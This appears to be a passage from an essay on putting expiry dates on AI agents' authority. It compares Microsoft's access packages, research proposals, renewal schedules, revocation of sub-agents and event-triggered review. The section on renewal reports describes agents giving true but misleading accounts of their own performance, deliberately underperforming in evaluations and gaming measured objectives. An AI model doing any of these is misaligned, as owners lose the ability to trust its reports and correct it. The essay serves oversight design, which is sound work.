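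This weakens the special advantage of expiry. If a lapse would stop the business, the threat of one is not credible, and accidental lapses become dangerous instead of merely annoying. It doesn't favour periodic review, though, since a reviewer has just as much trouble ending a grant that nobody can replace.

The usual reply is to keep a fallback and rehearse the lapse. The employee might choose the suppliers for one week each quarter while the assistant is switched off. If the assistant normally saves her eight hours a week, the rehearsals would take 32 hours a year, or 960 dollars at 30 dollars an hour, and probably lead to a few worse purchases. Over three years the firm would spend 2,880 dollars so that taking the work back costs 1,000 dollars instead of 9,000. On those figures alone, the rehearsals are worth it if the chance that she will want the work back is more than about one in three.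 They would also help if the assistant's vendor went out of business or if the assistant was switched off because someone forgot to renew it.

Airlines face the same choice with autopilots. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried that continuous automation would weaken pilots' ability to recover from an emergency. Airlines can justify the expense because the consequences of failure are obvious, but a manager who proposes to do refunds by hand for four weeks a year will find it harder to justify.

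Occasional practice may not be enough, either. In the Polish centres, doctors did nearly half of the later colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without AI. If detection fell because they lost skill, they lost it while still regularly working unaided, and practising one week a quarter would be a weak defence. If it fell because of workload or a different mix of patients, the study is no evidence against rehearsals. Buying parts is also easier to relearn than spotting a flat growth on a moving screen. The owner can time each rehearsal, and if they get slower every quarter, that is a sign that her fallback is disappearing.

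Rehearsals take a lot of time when a company has many grants. At 32 hours each, 50 of them would take 1,600 hours a year, which is most of a full-time job. A company could exempt trivial grants, or those for which it can hire outside help within a day. But if it insists on a working fallback for every important grant, the manager who wants one will have to take on that work when she asks for it. She would still want to hand over a stream of refund emails, but the extra work would give her a reason to hesitate.

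## Expiring authority for AI agents

If the bicycle firm's owner wrote "refund grant ends" in her calendar for 31 December, the assistant would still pay refunds in January unless she or some software stopped it. Vendors have begun to sell such software for AI agents, and researchers have proposed much more. Most of it puts an end date on an agent's credentials or its access to particular systems. The few schemes that would end the mandate itself are still proposals.

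### What Microsoft has built

Microsoft Entra can now give an AI agent its own identity. The agent can get its permissions through an *access package*, which grants access to named resources from a start date to an end date. Each agent should have a human sponsor. As the end date approaches, Microsoft notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension if company policy allows one. The request can start a new round of approval. According to Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments*, the access lapses unless the sponsor acts to extend it.

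This comes fairly close to renewing a mandate, because the notice goes to the agent's sponsor. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* distinguishes the sponsor, who answers for an agent's purpose, from the technical administrators who run it. At the bicycle firm, the sponsor would be the owner. But she is still extending only access. If the package contains the purchasing account and the stock list, she can extend access to both without considering whether she wants an AI system to choose her suppliers.

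Companies can also bypass the end dates. Microsoft warns that access has no expiry when an engineer assigns permissions to an agent directly, outside a package. When a sponsor leaves the company, the software passes her agents to her manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. The manager then gets the notices, but a manager who has just inherited 15 agents may not know which of them matter, and extending them all is the choice least likely to break anything. Microsoft labels several of these features as previews, so it is too early to know how sponsors will use them.

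### What researchers and practitioners have proposed

Short-lived credentials don't solve what Surapani and colleagues call *authorization decay*. Authority that was right when given becomes stale or excessive when the agent finishes the task, the user changes her instructions, or a file becomes more sensitive. A token can remain valid after the task ends, or expire in the middle of it. A call that made sense as an agent's first step may be wrong as its fiftieth. Surapani and colleagues suggest limiting the number of uses, ending authority with the task, and asking a person for approval again at checkpoints. They warn that asking too often causes fatigue and leads people to give broad "remember my approval" grants, much as Claude Code's users did when they clicked "don't ask again".

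*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes basing permissions on what is at stake. Agents could hold standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. In high-stakes fields such as health care, they would get access only when a task required it and lose it when the task ended, with a person approving the access first where appropriate. If an agent's reputation score fell suddenly or a monitor flagged suspicious behaviour, its access tokens would stop working at once, as would those of any agents it had passed work to.

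That protects well against a single bad action. It protects less against accumulated delegation, because the standing permissions cover the kind of minor, reversible work that the bicycle firm handed over step by step. Tomašev and colleagues want organisations to check that the combined effect of many permissions stays within their safety rules, but someone would first have to decide how large an effect to allow.

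Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet company Cloudflare, makes every credential expire when its task ends. In one example, a scheduler starts a finance agent each night, and the agent gets at most ten minutes to read a payment report and two ledgers and post a summary. Renewing the credential cannot extend the task beyond this limit. But the permissions come from a template that somebody approved once and the scheduler reuses every night, so one decision leads to 365 short-lived credentials a year. Software would compare the template with the agent's activity and suggest changes to a person. If nobody acts on the suggestions, the template stays in force, which makes it a standing grant under periodic review.

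The clearest statements of the difference between a credential and a mandate come from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which drafts identity standards. In the draft *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci notes that refreshing a token at three in the morning doesn't reauthorise a mission that began at nine. Bucci calls it "ghost execution" when valid credentials keep an agent working after its purpose has ended. An end date limits how long a stale grant can do harm, but Bucci thinks a grant should end as soon as nobody can justify it, even on the second day of a one-year term. *From Passports to Power of Attorney* proposes a separate mandate record, under which authority would end when the agent met its objective, even if its token was still valid.

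This would work well for a task with a clear end. The bicycle firm's refund work never finishes, so a system would have no end to detect, and the owner would have to decide that she no longer wanted the work done.

Cyber Daily's *Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions*, an opinion piece, would make someone take that decision. It proposes an *authority lease*, which lets an agent do a defined job for a defined period and ends unless a named human owner revalidates it. The lease contains:

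- the name of the person accountable for the agent;
- a narrow business purpose in ordinary language;
- the systems, data and actions that the agent may use;
- a date;
- the evidence that renewal will require, such as how often people had to step in.

A company could start by giving three agents 30-day leases on their authority. Five days before renewal, the owner of each lease would answer four questions. Is the original purpose still valid? Does the agent need every permission it has? What exceptions or human interventions occurred? What would happen to the business if the agent acted incorrectly tomorrow? The company would then count the permissions it had removed and the agents it could no longer justify.

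The lease puts an expiry date on a mandate and records its purpose so that people can question it. But the piece reports no trial, and it allows the lease to contain "a fixed expiration or review date", although authority ends by default at an expiration date and continues by default after a review date. The questions also deal with one agent's job at a time, so careful answers could still miss how grants of authority interact.

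| Scheme | Status | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's access packages | Product, partly in preview | Access to named resources | Permissions assigned directly |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Proposal | High-stakes permissions, with each task | Standing permissions for low-stakes work |
| Silverlock | Reference design | The credential, with each task | The template behind it |
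| *From Passports to Power of Attorney* | Proposal | The mandate, when the agent meets its objective | Work with no finishing point |
| Cyber Daily's authority lease | Proposal | The mandate, on a date | The whole mandate, if the date is only for review |

### A date, a task or a number of uses

If a grant of authority expires when its task is finished, the agent doesn't keep authority it no longer needs, and nobody has to guess how long the work will take. This suits jobs such as moving a database or preparing one report. For continuing work, the company has to choose a date or some other limit.

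*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) limits a lease by the number of sensitive actions the agent may take, and notes that a company could add a deadline. Suppose the bicycle firm's assistant normally pays 80 refunds a month, and the owner sets the grant to end after 500 refunds or on 31 December, whichever comes first. At the usual rate, 500 refunds would last about six months. If somebody flooded the firm with false complaints, the grant might end within a week. With each refund under 50 dollars, the firm could lose at most about 25,000 dollars, whereas a deadline alone would not cap the loss.

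But a count can run out at a bad time. A faulty batch of brake cables would bring a rush of honest refund requests, and the assistant would stop paying them just when customers most needed an answer. The owner could ask for a warning at 400.

### The length of the term

Suppose a company has 120 mandates and needs 20 minutes to examine each one properly. Renewing them all once takes 40 hours. If a mandate goes bad at a random moment, it will on average run for half a term before anyone looks at it:

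| Renewal schedule | Hours a year | Average wait before someone looks |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 yearly | 40 | 6 months |
| All 120 quarterly | 160 | 6 weeks |
| All 120 monthly | 480 | 2 weeks |
| 20 weighty ones monthly, 100 light ones yearly | About 113 | 2 weeks for the weighty ones, 6 months for the light ones |

As terms get shorter, each month of unwanted authority avoided soon takes far more work. Suppose six of the 120 mandates go bad each year, and examiners always notice at the next renewal. Moving from yearly to quarterly renewal takes 120 extra hours and ends each bad mandate about four and a half months sooner, which avoids 27 months of unwanted authority in total, at about four and a half hours per month avoided. Moving from quarterly to monthly takes another 320 hours and avoids only six more months, at about 53 hours each.

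The mixed schedule takes less time than quarterly renewal for everything, and it includes three times as many examinations of the weighty mandates. Renewing those 20 quarterly might be better still, because it would cut the total to 60 hours a year and an examiner can usually learn more from three months of records than from one. A short first term suits a new mandate, because the company knows least about it then.

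Deciding which mandates are light is difficult. The bicycle firm's owner would have called all four of hers light when she made them. A company could count a mandate as weighty if it lets an agent spend large sums, deal with outsiders or do things that people can't undo, or if it feeds into another mandate that allows any of these.

### What happens on the date

The simplest rule is that the agent stops when its authority expires. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, another Decentralized Identity Foundation draft, recommend denying any action that a system can't confirm as authorised, even during a network failure. Bucci allows exceptions for emergency access and safety-critical systems if the designers justify them explicitly. For example, an agent that adjusts the cooling in a chemical plant shouldn't stop because the manager who would renew its authority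 is on holiday.

A gentler rule only reduces the agent's authority at expiry. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, an agent has a small baseline of permissions, gets temporary ones when it needs them, and returns to the baseline when they expire. The bicycle firm's assistant could go back to drafting refunds for an employee to send. The firm would keep most of the convenience, so the owner could let the grant lapse without much fear. An employee would also see the refunds again, which might help the owner decide whether to restore the grant.

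Reduced authority also has weaknesses. If the employee sends every draft without reading it, the reduction changes little. The baseline can also grow, because the proposal lets an owner approve a larger one when an agent repeatedly requests the same permissions for legitimate reasons. If she approves a small increase every few months, authority instead accumulates in the baseline, which has no end date.

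Some work has to continue at full capacity, so a person must take over. That person must still know how to do the work and have enough notice to free up time.

Whichever rule applies, an owner who doesn't respond may have decided against the grant, or she may be in hospital. Bucci wants systems to take account of whether the person who made a grant can still direct it, and to pass authority to someone she has chosen in advance if she becomes unreachable. Bucci also wants them to refuse new instructions from someone too impaired to give them, which would presumably include a renewal. It is hard to see how software could judge impairment reliably, but an owner can easily name a deputy. The deputy could extend the bicycle firm's grants for 30 days at a time until the owner returned.

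### Who may renew

Expiry fails if the agent can renew its own authority. *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), a draft technical standard, requires the user to sign each grant with a private key, and no other key can sign one. The grant includes a time window, and the system must record the grant in a permanent log before the agent starts work.

A log of renewals doesn't prove that a person approved them. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent holds long-lived authority through a series of short grants, which a controller renews at intervals, logging each renewal. If the controller is software with a standing instruction to renew, an auditor will find a list of renewals that nobody individually decided to make.

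*ERC-8370*, a proposal on a forum for the Ethereum blockchain, addresses the worry that any power to renew authority weakens the limit on it. The agents in the original design had authority that could only shrink, so a renewal function would be the first part of the design to loosen any restriction. The favoured solution is to fix the length and number of periods when somebody creates the agent. With four periods of three months, the agent could continue for at most a year before somebody had to make a new grant. This should prevent the endless extensions that Lord Gardiner hated, although people could copy the old terms into a new grant without reading them.

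Whoever renews an agent's authority also needs the power to refuse. *The Day-One Permissions Nobody Revoked on Day Ninety*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a common arrangement in which one team gave the agent its permissions, another writes the security policy, a third keeps the agent running, and none of them is responsible for the whole. The post recommends requiring a written reason for every permission. Without the reasons, the next engineer can't tell which permissions the agent needs, so she renews them all. The post also recommends giving one team authority to refuse renewals, and favours the team that runs the agent. That team knows the agent best, but it also has the most to lose from a refusal, so someone outside it should decide on the important mandates.

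### Tasks and sub-agents that are still running

Suppose the bicycle firm's supplier grant ends at midnight on 31 December. At 11:50 p.m., the assistant tells a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of its work, to order brake cables. At midnight the firm's software cancels the task, revokes the assistant's token and shuts down the program, and each step reports success. The order may still go through on New Year's Day, because the wholesaler's queue accepted it before midnight and doesn't check the token again.

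Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, work out what a complete stop would take:

1. The software records a cut-off, after which nobody can issue new authority under the old grant.
2. Each outside service that could still act installs a block, or "fence", which refuses anything that depends on the old grant.
3. The software accounts for all the work that was under way, including messages travelling from one service to another.
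4. It declares the authority ended only if everything is accounted for. If a service can't report, the result is "indeterminate", however long the firm waits.

A late action got through in all three test runs that used only cancellation or only the cut-off, but failed in both runs that added fences. The tests involved no real outside services, so they show that the method can work but not that wholesalers would install the fences.

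A sub-agent may also work under two grants. If the one that orders brake cables also orders packaging under a separate grant, shutting it down when the supplier grant expires would stop legitimate work. If the firm left it running, it might keep using the expired grant. Zhu and Wang would let it continue only after the software had explicitly moved it to the packaging grant.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* requires a sub-agent's permission to end no later than the original permission. Time limits don't control quantities, however. In an example from Zhou and Zhang's *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an agent with permission to buy one item asks two sub-agents to buy it. The sub-agents buy two items in total, even though each stays within its own limit of one.

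When a grant of authority ends, how much a firm can stop depends on how far the work has gone. Ending the grant blocks future access to a data source, but the firm needs the other service's cooperation to stop a request the agent has already sent, and nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient. If a purchase times out just as the grant ends, the firm may not know whether it went through. Zhou and Zhang advise asking the service, and assuming the purchase may have gone through until the service answers.

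Revocation should therefore do more than cancel credentials. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that it also stop pending automated work and trigger any duty to delete data. Bucci and Lu want organisations to decide in advance whether actions under way may finish. The bicycle firm might keep orders that a supplier has confirmed, cancel the rest, and give an employee a list of both. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends testing agent protocols by revoking authority partway through a long action, and distinguishing systems that pass from those that only offer the protocol. Any company buying an agent could ask for the results of such a test.

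### Agents that multiply and change

Companies may soon have too many grants for anyone to examine separately. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security When Authorization Outlives Intent* reports that some enterprises have 144 non-human identities, which include ordinary programs as well as AI agents, for every human one. At that ratio, a company with 500 staff would have 72,000 of them. Examining each for 20 minutes a year would take 24,000 hours, or about 13 people working full-time. The ratio describes extreme cases and comes from a vendor-written article, but even a tenth of that work would be too much for most companies. People can realistically renew only broad mandates, such as "agents may answer customers' emails", while software expires the thousands of credentials beneath them.

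An AI agent may also have a new model and new tools by the time its authority comes up for renewal, whereas an employee would still be the same person. Eleven months of good refund decisions by the old model would be weak evidence about the new one. The tools can change without anyone updating the agent's own software. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email or payments. They recommend a new approval whenever an agent's tools change. They also cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories in about 15 months, so such changes may be frequent.

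*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* proposes recording a measurement of the agent when it receives its lease, along with the range of changes it is allowed to undergo. A change outside that range would invalidate the lease, whatever its date. The range is hard to set. If it excludes minor corrections to the agent's instructions, the owner will get constant requests and start approving them by habit. If it includes a new model, the owner may be renewing a system she has never tried.

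### When an AI writes the case for its own renewal

A manager with 20 renewals due will probably ask an AI system how each agent has performed, and may well ask the agent itself. The agent's answer can be true but misleading. The bicycle firm's assistant might accurately report that it paid 960 refunds last year, replied within four minutes on average and received three complaints. Many of the refunds could still have been mistakes, because customers who receive money they weren't owed seldom complain.

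Renewal reports may have worse problems than innocent omissions. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They also cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed in evaluations or recognised that they were being evaluated. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey of agents that met the objective their designers measured while defeating the one the designers intended. If a vendor trained agents to get their leases renewed, the agents might learn to write persuasive reports rather than accurate ones.

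Silverlock adds that an attacker who can influence what an agent does can also influence its account of what it did. The evidence should therefore come from systems outside the model that record its actions directly. At the bicycle firm, this could be the payment company's records. The owner could pick 20 refunds at random and check each against its order, which might take a minute per refund. If one refund in ten was a mistake, she would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If one in 50 was a mistake, her chance would fall to 33%, so a sample this small would probably reveal a high error rate but could easily miss a low one.

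The owner can still use AI to prepare the decision. She might ask a different system to make the best case against renewal from the same records. That system could share the assistant's blind spots, especially if both use the same model, but she would at least have read an argument against renewing. She should write the reason for renewing herself, even if only in one sentence, because an AI-written reason would not show that she had thought about the decision.

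### Reviewing a grant when something happens

An expiry date is not tied to when something goes wrong. If the bicycle firm's assistant gets a new model in February, the owner may not examine its refund grant until December. Under *event-triggered review*, she would examine it when the model changed. Surapani and colleagues list events that should lead to revocation, including the end of a task, a changed model or prompt, a leaked credential and an abnormal pattern of calls.

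Continuous monitoring can act even faster, because software can narrow an agent's authority without waiting for a person. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), authority shrinks when the assurance behind an agent weakens and can recover when the assurance returns, up to a ceiling the principal has set. The paper argues that agents need such controls because they lack the professional norms and career worries that restrain employees. Continuous monitoring is clearly better than an expiry date for catching malfunctions, because an agent that starts deleting files needs to stop within seconds.

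Event-triggered review can also save work. If 20 of the company's 120 mandates have a triggering event each year, the reviews take less than seven hours, compared with 40 for yearly renewal. The saving depends on events being rare and affecting few mandates at once. If a vendor replaces the model behind all 120 mandates four times a year, the reviews take 160 hours, as much as quarterly renewal.

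Triggers work only for changes that somebody thought to list and that software can detect. No log at the bicycle firm records that an employee is slowly forgetting suppliers' prices. Cyber Daily notes that people stop noticing an automated process once it has worked for several weeks, and a long run of success doesn't set off any trigger. Monitoring, like the classifier in Claude Code, can't detect whether the owner still wants the mandate. If authority recovers automatically when the measurements improve, the agent can regain it without anyone deciding that it should.

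Event-triggered review has the same default as periodic review, because the grant continues if no trigger fires or if the monitoring fails. A company can change this default by having each grant expire after a year and reviewing it sooner if a listed event occurs. With 20 separate events a year, this would take the company about 47 hours a year, seven more than yearly expiry alone.
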